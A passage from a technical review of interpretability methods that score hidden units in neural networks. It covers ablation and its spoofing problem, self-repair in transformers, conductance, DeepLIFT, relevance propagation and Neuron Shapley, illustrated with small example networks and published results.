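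Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the replacement values on a common scale. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked for a verdict. Suppose a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2. Replacing a with the value v is then a dose of

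λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. If the activations are 3 and 1, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which goes past the partner's value. If they are 2.1 and 1.9, it is a dose of −20. In both cases, zero ablation reverses the neuron's signal rather than removing it, by an amount that the experimenter didn't choose and that varies between pairs. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but it can also be a large dose when the two activations are nearly equal.

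### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that the later layers would have used, and only this damage reflects what the feature contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The new value may cause the network to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the other features and lead to activations that never occurred in training.

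The either-or and both-needed networks show how large the effect of spoofing can be. Suppose that only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever occur, equally often, and let the loss be the squared change in the output. Since z₁ and z₂ are always equal, deleting z₁ removes no information that z₂ does not also carry. The average loss after replacing z₁ still depends on the method:

| Network | Zero | Mean (½) | Resample (0 or 1) | Optimal |
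|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 (constant 0) |
| Both-needed | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 (constant 1) |

For example, mean ablation sets z₁ to ½, a value it never takes. At (0, 0) the either-or network then outputs ½ instead of 0, a squared error of 0.25 on half the inputs. All the losses in the table come from spoofing, and each network has some constant replacement value that avoids them.

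Optimal ablation uses that constant:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(g(z with zⱼ = a), g(z))],

where E is the average over inputs. No total ablation can have a smaller score, and the proof is short. Let ℓ(a) be the average loss when the feature has the constant value a on every input. A total ablation draws its replacement A at random, independently of the input. Among the runs where A happens to equal a, the inputs are still a fair sample, so the average loss is ℓ(a). The overall loss is therefore an average of the values ℓ(A), and an average cannot be lower than the minimum, ℓ(a*). Zero and mean ablation are the special cases in which A is always the same number.

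So if another total method gives a larger score, the excess must be spoofing, because the constant a* also contains no information about the input. The proof does not cover matched inputs, since their replacement values depend on the input. It also does not show that optimal ablation is free of spoofing, because every possible value of a feature may be somewhat misleading.

There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. They tested the method on name completion in GPT-2 small. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Li and Janson ablated each head and each block in turn, and compared the methods by the optimal score as a share of the other method's score and by rank correlation with matched-input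 ablation. The rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the components in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Optimal score as a share of this method's score (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By the argument above, spoofing accounted for about 89% of the zero-ablation score and two thirds of the mean-ablation score for the median component. The rank correlations are weaker evidence. Matched-input ablation is a sensible standard because it changes little else, but it leaves some information in place and is only the best comparison available. The finding also comes from a single task in a small model.

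Li and Janson also tested the method on circuits, small sets of components that are supposed to be enough for a task. The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it. Researchers had already worked out a circuit for name completion by hand. With mean, resample or matched-input ablation, a search algorithm found smaller circuits with a loss 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. Li and Janson conclude that the older methods had penalised the hand-built circuit for spoofing by the components outside it. This conclusion assumes that the hand-built circuit was roughly right.

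Optimal ablation may not show what happens when a feature is switched off. In the both-needed example, the optimal constant leaves z₁ permanently on, and z₁'s score is 0. This correctly measures the information lost, since z₂ carries the same information, but switching z₁ off at (1, 1) would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The constant also depends on the dataset and the loss, so a feature can have a different "removed" state for every task.

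### The dispute over selective units

The result of an ablation also depends on whether one looks at performance overall or on particular classes. This was the source of a dispute in 2018 over units that respond mainly to one class, such as the dog-face filters in Zeiler and Fergus's classifier. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and recorded the increase in loss on test images.

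A unit's selectivity hardly predicted the damage from removing it. In a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective filters tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying networks through such units could be misleading.

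Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by looking at each class separately. They used a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

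A 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers average accuracy by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points, so a large loss in a single class barely changes the overall figure. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it reduces overall accuracy, but found that removing more selective units did more damage to the class most affected.

The largest of 365 drops could be big by chance, because each class had only 200 test images. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's coordinates at random and removed random directions instead of units. The largest drops were smaller than those from removing units, so the damage to particular classes came from the units themselves and not just from picking the worst class. The two papers' measurements are therefore compatible.

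Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raised a different objection in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Ablating a unit in a trained network shows what happens when a network that developed with that unit loses it, but not whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. To test that, they had trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. These performed about as well as ordinary networks and sometimes better, so selectivity is largely unnecessary for good performance. This limits what ablation can reveal about networks in general, but it matters less when explaining how one particular network's features affect its output.

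### Compensation by later layers

Leavitt and Morcos also mention a study of a well-known neuron that tracks the sentiment of a text. Ablating it had very little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. One reason for such results is redundancy, as in the either-or network. Another is that later layers can partly compensate for the ablation.

Transformers make this response easy to measure. Apart from a rescaling step, each logit is a weighted sum of the final values of the residual stream, to which every component adds its output. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component adds to the logit of the right answer, which is its direct effect. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the resulting changes in later components.

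In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. It should be at least as large if ablation also damages the components that depend on the missing output. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the right answer's logit than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which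 had been an earlier explanation for such compensation. Dropout switches off units at random during training and so favors networks with redundant components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. In one of their examples, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found such compensation in several model families. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

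Part of it is a by-product of the rescaling step. Before it computes the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the logit was 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss, although no other component did anything different. In many layers, rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda present this figure as indicative, not precise. Zero ablation shrinks the stream most reliably. For one head they examined closely, the stream shrank every time with zero ablation and 91% of the time with resampling, on the tokens where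 the head mattered most. They recommend either holding S fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

Another part comes from components that counteract earlier ones. Suppose component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N responds to P by subtracting 0.7x. Removing P also removes N's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This drop correctly measures how much having P in the model raises the logit. It looks like compensation because it is smaller than P's direct effect of x, but no other component has taken over P's role.

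Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation is of this kind. They varied the dose given to one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict in each of four language models, and measured how much later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of a later direction r was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, whereas a direction that switches on only when the signal disappears would give a flat line followed by a rise. Fifty-two of the 68 had a negative slope, so they opposed the signal more as it grew stronger. Ahmad and colleagues call these directions counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. On name completion in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed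 the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

The evidence for the four larger models comes from only one kind of question, with a one-word answer. The directions tested also had effects on words like "true" and "false" that were visible in the weights, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

Removing components one at a time can also miss the ones that compensate for others. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output, along with eight known backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin between the correct name and its competitor by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Similarly, removing either unit of the either-or network has no effect unless the other is already gone.

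Ordinary ablation scores were little help in finding the backup heads. A random backup had a higher score than a random other head 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gong and colleagues then scored each head by how much its ablation effect grew after they had removed the main heads, and the figure rose to 94%. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing. The method only works if the main heads are already known.

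Gong and colleagues describe a backup as dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues describe the same kind of behaviour as a counterweight letting go. Both descriptions can fit the same measurements. A direction with own_r = 1 and γ_r = −1 appears dormant in the intact model, where λ = 1, because two contributions cancel to give 0. When the signal is gone and λ = 0, the direction contributes 1.

Rushing and Nanda point out that partial compensation does little harm if the aim is only to find the most important components. A few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large fractional error in their scores would seldom change which ones rank highest. The size of the score is less dependable, especially for comparing models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) broke down the response to ablation during name completion in six Pythia models, which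 differ in size but share the same training data. In each model they removed enough name-copying heads to take away a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model more than compensated, ending about 0.05 logits above its starting point. The 12-billion-parameter model compensated only partly and ended about 0.38 logits below its starting point.

Much of the difference came from heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. In the small model, these heads subtracted about 1.1 logits before ablation and less afterwards, which accounted for most of the compensation. In the large model they subtracted only 0.2 logits to begin with, so subtracting less could make up little of the loss. The remaining heads also offset less of the loss in the larger models. From ablation alone, one would conclude that the name-copying heads were useless in the small model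 and important in the large one, although their direct contribution was the same in both.

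## Gradients accumulated along a path: internal influence, conductance and their relatives

Ablation requires a separate run of the network for every unit. Gradients take much less computation, because one backward pass, the same calculation used to adjust the weights during training, gives the derivative ∂g/∂zⱼ for every unit in a layer at once. The difficulty is turning these derivatives into a measure of how much each unit contributed.

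### Activation and gradient times activation

The simplest score is the unit's activation. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so it cannot show whether the unit raised or lowered the output. In the cancelling network, all three units score 1, although z₁ adds 2 to the output and z₂ subtracts 2.

Multiplying the activation by the gradient, zⱼ × ∂g/∂zⱼ, restores the sign and gives 2, −2 and 1 for the cancelling network. But the formula uses only the slope at the current input, so it is wrong when the slope changes as the activations fall to zero. In the either-or network at (1, 1), the output has already flattened, so the gradient is zero and both units score 0. In the both-needed network, the gradient for each unit is 1, so both units score 1, which makes a total of 2 for an output of 1.

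The score can also jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, the score of x is 0. Just above 10, the output is still almost 0, but the score is slightly more than 10 because the formula leaves out the constant −10.

### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues average the gradient over a set of inputs instead of taking it at one:

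χⱼ = E[∂g/∂zⱼ], with the derivative taken at h(x) and x drawn from a distribution P

They call this internal influence, and the researcher chooses P to fit the question. If P is one photograph, χⱼ is the ordinary gradient. If P is every photograph of a class, χⱼ is how sensitive the output is to the unit, on average, across that class. P can also be the line of images from a black image to the photograph, as in Integrated Gradients. That line includes images for which the output has not yet flattened, so each unit of the either-or network scores ½.

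The researcher also chooses which output to explain. When that output was the difference between the image classifier VGG16's scores for "sports car" and "convertible", the most influential filter in one layer usually responded to the top of the car.

Leino and colleagues prove that only their measure meets their five requirements. Much of the measure's form follows from one of these, that each element's score must be its weight when the output is a weighted sum. Requiring the score to be the weight times the element's change would lead to a different measure.

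Their main experiment used the first fully connected layer of VGG16, which has 4,096 units. For a given class, they kept the units with the most positive and most negative influence, set the others to zero, and used the resulting network as a yes-or-no classifier for that class. For comparison, they built classifiers from the units with the highest average activation. The table gives the share of each class's images that the classifiers recognised.

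| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of the classifiers gave a false positive. When units were chosen by influence, the best classifiers used less than a quarter of the layer, and as few as 1% of the units could match the full network. When units were chosen by activation, matching the full network took at least half of them, and classifiers using around 1% recognised nothing. Leino and colleagues searched over the number of units to keep and reported the best results, so the figures may somewhat overstate the performance of both methods. Some of the improvement over the full network probably comes from removing evidence for competing classes. Even so,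 the comparison shows that a strongly active unit is often not one that the class score depends on.

### When influence has the wrong sign

Internal influence ignores how far a unit has moved from its baseline. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one hidden unit, z = −x, and outputs z. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The unit's influence is +1, because raising z would raise the output. But z went down, and as the only unit in its layer, it accounts for the output's entire fall.

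Leino and colleagues reply that these are different quantities. Influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, while attribution measures how much of the output is due to it, and they see no reason why sensitivities should add up to any particular total. This seems right but incomplete. Someone who plans to turn a unit up or down needs the +1, while someone who wants to know what the unit contributed to this particular prediction needs the −1.

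### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues obtain the second kind of score from Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each input's change from the baseline x′ by its average gradient along the path. By the chain rule, an input's gradient is a sum over the units of a hidden layer:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂g/∂zⱼ) · (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Each term belongs to one unit. Keeping only the term for unit j gives the part of input i's score that passes through it:

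Condⱼ,ᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂zⱼ) · (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

Summing this over all inputs i gives the conductance of unit j. In the cancelling network, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 0, and conductance shows that this is the sum of 2 through z₁ and −2 through z₂. The conductance of a filter is the sum of the conductances of all the numbers in its map.

Summing Condⱼ,ᵢ over all units j in the layer undoes the chain rule and gives input i's Integrated Gradients score. Integrated Gradients is complete, so summing these scores over all inputs gives f(x) − f(x′), which makes conductance complete too. This argument requires every route from input to output to pass through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses each MLP block, so the conductances of one block's neurons sum only to the part of the change that passes through that block.

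Computing ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of unit and input is expensive, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their main test to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a way round it. Along the straight path, xᵢ(α) = x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is just the rate dxᵢ/dα. Moving the sum over inputs inside the integral gives

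Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂zⱼ) · [Σᵢ (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dα)] dα

By the chain rule again, the bracket is the rate at which the unit itself changes, dzⱼ/dα. The inputs have dropped out of the formula. With n steps along the path, x⁽⁰⁾ = x′ to x⁽ⁿ⁾ = x, the conductance is approximately

Condⱼ ≈ Σₖ ∂g/∂zⱼ (at x⁽ᵏ⁾) × [zⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − zⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)]

At each step as the black image brightens into the photograph, one multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the output's sensitivity to that unit. Shrikumar and colleagues call this form Neuron Integrated Gradients. It needs only one backward pass per step to score every unit in the layer.

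In the either-or network, both units rise steadily from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 until their sum reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. Each unit therefore scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. In the both-needed network, the gradient is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, so each unit again scores ½.

| Network | Activation | Gradient × activation | Conductance | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
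| Cancelling | 1, 1, 1 | 2, −2, 1 | 2, −2, 1 | 1 |
| Either-or | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Both-needed | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |

Internal influence along the same path equals conductance in all three networks, because every unit moves from 0 to 1 at a constant rate. Conductance gives the units the same scores in the either-or and both-needed networks, although removing one unit changes the output only in the both-needed network. Ablation distinguishes the two cases, but its scores do not add up to the output.

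### Tests against ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier from Google, scoring 5,484 filters across nine blocks of layers. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, removed them one at a time, and recorded how much the predicted label's logit fell. They did the same with the other three measures, then repeated the comparison on a text classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative.

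| Measure | Correlation with ablation, Inception | Correlation with ablation, text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The test favours gradient times activation, so the top score does not make it the best measure. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step. In the three example networks, gradient times activation matches the zero-ablation score exactly, including the two zeros in the either-or network. A complete measure has to disagree with single ablations wherever units substitute for each other or depend on each other. The test is more informative about activation and internal influence, because this bias does not explain their poor scores. The negative correlation in the text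 classifier arose because internal influence leaves out the change in the input, and the numbers that represented the words were mostly negative.

They also removed filters cumulatively, in order of conductance, until Inception changed its prediction. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16, so removing a handful of filters out of thousands can change a prediction. By contrast, removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 images.

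In another test, this one without ablation, Dhamdhere and colleagues picked a few filters with high average scores for five classes, such as five kinds of boat, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the classes using only those filters. Over four such sets of classes, five filters chosen by conductance gave 69% accuracy, against 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. With twenty filters, conductance's lead over gradient times activation was smaller, at 88% to 84%. But this test measures whether a filter carries information about the class, not whether the network depends on that filter.

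In the text classifier, almost every filter contributed to only positive or only negative sentiment. Splitting conductance by input word also revealed three filters that got much of their conductance from the phrase "not good". These filters had high conductance on other sentences with negations, with a few exceptions.

### DeepLIFT: one pass instead of many

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) produces complete scores without following a path. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline, and records the change Δ in every unit. It then uses ratios of these changes, called multipliers, where Integrated Gradients uses derivatives. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For a function of one variable, such as a ReLU, the "Rescale" rule sets the multiplier to Δoutput/Δinput. Multipliers combine across layers by the same chain rule as derivatives, so one backward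 pass is enough. A hidden unit's score is its multiplier times its change, so to score a hidden layer, the backward pass stops at that layer.

In the either-or network, the sum z₁ + z₂ rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is ½ and each unit scores ½. The both-needed network gives the same result. These scores match conductance, even though DeepLIFT doesn't use any points between the baseline and the input.

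The Rescale rule can still be one-sided. For min(a, b), it gives all the credit to the smaller number, as Integrated Gradients does. Another rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative parts of a change and averages the effect of adding each part before and after the other, which brings the result closer to a Shapley value.

Shrikumar and colleagues compared the methods on a classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from their values on the baseline, an all-black image, and reset them all at once to those values. They measured error as the average gap between the actual change in the output and the sum of those neurons' scores.

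| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 458 | 256 | 564 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422 | 146 | 15 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454 | 255 | 14 s |
| Gradient × change from baseline | 457 | 255 | 14 s |

DeepLIFT's advantage in the second layer came entirely from the RevealCancel rule, since with Rescale alone it did no better than conductance. Conductance did not improve with more steps, and its error stayed at 256 even with 100 of them. A plain gradient did equally well, which suggests that flattening was not much of a problem in this network, but Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same elsewhere. Their conductance code also handled only one image at a time, which made the difference in running time larger than it needed to be.

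The method that makes DeepLIFT fast also makes its scores depend on how a network is implemented, so two networks that compute the same function through different intermediate steps can receive different scores. Conductance does not have this problem as long as the units of the scored layer stay the same. If those units or their weights differ, conductance can differ too. For example, the networks c·z₁ − c·z₂ + z₃ give the same output for every input whatever the value of c, but z₁ has a conductance of c at (1, 1).

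### Dependence on the baseline and the path

All these contributions are relative to a baseline. If the baseline of the both-needed network is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), only z₂ changes along the path to (1, 1), so z₂ scores 1 and z₁ scores 0. In the either-or network with the same baseline, the output is 1 at both ends and both units score 0. Neither these scores nor those for the (0, 0) baseline are wrong, because they measure different changes.

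For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They use a black image for handwritten digits, because the background is black. For DNA sequences they use either the typical frequency of each letter or an average over several shuffled copies of the same sequence.

The scores also depend on the path. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives z₁ all the credit in the either-or network and z₂ all the credit in the both-needed network. These scores are as complete as the straight path's ½ and ½. The straight path treats the two units alike, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it passes through inputs that may never occur in use, such as a photograph at a tenth of its brightness. Leino and colleagues object to Integrated Gradients for this reason and require a measure to depend only on inputs from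 the chosen distribution.

Completeness does not determine how credit should be divided among units, and it does not ensure that the scores predict the effects of changes. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about complete methods that are also linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of their scores. Such methods, including Integrated Gradients, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves when its inputs change slightly. The either-or network gives some idea of why, since each unit scores ½ even though small changes to either one have no effect.

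### Conductance in language models

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, compared conductance with internal influence in BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words. Their baseline was an input with every word masked. They kept the activations at a few positions in each layer, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the model still chose correctly between two answers, such as "is" and "are". Across seven tasks, accuracy was 71% to 95% when they chose the positions by conductance, 49% to 71% with internal influence, and 52% to 60% with random choices. Their own method, which extends conductance to routes that pass through one chosen position in every layer, did best, with 96% to 100%.

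Others have used path gradients to search for individual neurons in the MLP blocks of larger models. According to *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), the usual procedure is to score the neurons, then suppress or amplify the highest-scoring ones to check their effect. Researchers first used it to look for neurons that store facts, and later for neurons linked to social biases and to particular languages or cultures. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) applies the procedure to parts of speech in Meta's Llama 3 and keeps only the neurons that rank highly in many sentences. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses such scores to choose which neurons to remove.

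These adaptations often make unstated changes to the formula. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish three versions, and a small example can show how they differ. Let the input x go from 0 to 2, with z₁ = |x − 1|, z₂ = x and output z₁ · z₂. The output is 0 at the start and 2 at the end. The unit z₁ falls from 1 to 0 and returns to 1.

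| Version | Score of z₁ | Score of z₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance: move the input, multiply the gradient by the unit's change at every step | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "IG-inputs": move the input, multiply the average gradient by the unit's total change | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "IG-activations": move the activations in a straight line instead of the input | 0 | 2 | 2 |

IG-inputs misses half the change in the output because it assumes that each unit moves at a constant rate. Arora and colleagues call its path "misspecified". The mistake may seldom matter in practice. *MIB*, the benchmark for locating mechanisms in language models, uses the same shortcut for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and *Matryoshka attribution* reports that the shortcut's scores agree strongly with conductance on that benchmark. Activations in transformers apparently change at a fairly even rate as one prompt is blended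 into another.

The activation version keeps completeness if all the units of a layer move together, but it may put the layer into states that no input produces. The formula in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) instead raises a single neuron's value from zero and adds up the gradients along the way. If everything else stays fixed, that sum approximates the output with the neuron minus the output without it, which is the neuron's zero-ablation score. So although the formula resembles Integrated Gradients, it can underrate a neuron whose function other neurons duplicate, just as ablation can.

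A finer path requires more passes, which adds up in models with billions of parameters. Some of these steps can be wasted, as is every step after the halfway point in the either-or network. A refinement called Integrated Decision Gradients reduces this waste by sampling mostly where the decision changes. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) describes it in a study of models that score how well a document fits a search query.

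The coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, and rotating them would change every individual score but not their sum. The choice of which units to score therefore matters as much as the choice of formula. Arora and colleagues scored two kinds of units in Llama 3.1 8B: the neurons inside the MLP blocks, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and the coordinates of the blocks' outputs, where it does not. They needed only about a hundredth as many neurons as output coordinates to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

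### Relevance propagation to hidden units

Relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant. In their simplest form the rules amount to gradient times input, with the same trouble from flat stretches and thresholds. Arora and colleagues use a version for transformers called RelP, which calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy treats several factors as constants, fixed at the values they had on the given input:

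- the number by which the model rescales the residual stream
- the weights with which each attention head reads earlier tokens
- the factor by which the nonlinear rule in an MLP block scales each value

The only nonlinearity left is in the MLP blocks, which multiply two weighted sums together. Gradient times input counts such a product twice. For h = x · x at x = 3, h is 9, but gradient times input is 6 × 3 = 18. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product, so the scores again add up to the output. A neuron's score is its gradient in the simplified copy times either its activation or the difference between its activations on two prompts.

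This proof of completeness applies only to layers without added constants. In the both-needed network, treating the ReLU's factor as fixed would still give scores of 1 and 1, because the added −1 is not assigned to any unit. RelP also misses any effect a neuron has by changing which positions later attention heads attend to, because it holds their attention weights fixed.

RelP did well despite these simplifications. When Arora and colleagues kept about 200 MLP neurons selected by RelP and replaced the rest with their means, Llama retained almost all of its preference for the correct verb form. Replacing only those 200 removed almost all of the preference. The activation version of Integrated Gradients needed more neurons for the same result, and it required ten backward passes where RelP needs one. RelP's advantage was smaller on *MIB*, which works with much larger components. Its average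 error there was 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the input version of Integrated Gradients and 0.08 for a method that uses a single ordinary gradient.

Arora and colleagues also tested a single neuron. They asked the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, RelP identified 257 neurons, several of which respond to mentions of state capitals. By rescaling only the activation of the highest-scoring neuron in that group, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of the 50 questions.

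## Shapley values and learned masks: scoring units that act together

Removing one unit at a time gives each unit a score of 0 in the either-or network and 1 in the both-needed network, although each network's output is 1 above its baseline. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such relations as logic gates. Units that can each produce the effect alone form an OR gate, units that produce it only together form an AND gate, and units whose effects sum form an ADDER, as in the cancelling network.

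Telling these cases apart requires removing units together, and the number of combinations doubles with every added unit. For an image classifier with 17,216 filters, that number has more than 5,000 digits. Shapley values average over a random sample of combinations, while learned masks search for one especially informative combination.

### The Shapley value of a unit

The rule that SHAP uses for input features also works for hidden units. Let V(S) be the output score, or a measure of performance such as accuracy, when only the units in the set S are intact. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in V from restoring it:

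φⱼ = average over all orders of [V(units before j, plus j) − V(units before j)]

In the either-or network, whichever unit comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing. In the both-needed network, the second unit adds 1 and the first adds nothing. Each unit comes first in half the orders, so all four units score ½.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply this rule to the filters of image classifiers. They justify it by four properties:

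- The scores add up to the difference between V with all units intact and V with none.
- A unit that never changes V, whatever set it joins, scores 0.
- Two units that have the same effect on every set of other units get the same score.
- If V is the sum of two measures, each unit's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

No other scoring rule has all four. To see why, take a measure that equals 1 when every unit in some group R is present and 0 otherwise. Units outside R have no effect and units inside it are interchangeable, so each member must receive 1/|R|. Any V is a constant plus a weighted sum of all-or-nothing measures like this one, so the fourth property determines the other scores. For example, the either-or output at (1, 1) is

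[z₁ present] + [z₂ present] − [both present],

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The unit z₁ gets 1 from the first term, 0 from the second and −½ from the third.

The output of the both-needed network is only the third term, with a weight of +1 instead of −1. That weight shows whether the two units replace or require each other, but each unit scores ½ in both networks. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) warn that individual contributions cannot reveal such dependence, and suggest also scoring pairs of units.

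Ghorbani and Zou also remove filters from all layers together. If a filter in one layer works only through a filter in the next, the two share the credit. Conductance would give each full credit, because its scores in each layer add up to the whole output.

### Where Shapley values and conductance differ

In the three example networks, the Shapley values equal the conductances, but the two can differ when units move by different amounts. One example is the both-needed network with activations (2, 1) and a baseline of zero, where the output max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1) rises from 0 to 2.

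| Units restored | None | z₁ only | z₂ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If z₁ comes first, each unit adds 1. If z₂ comes first, it adds nothing and z₁ then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for z₁ and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for z₂.

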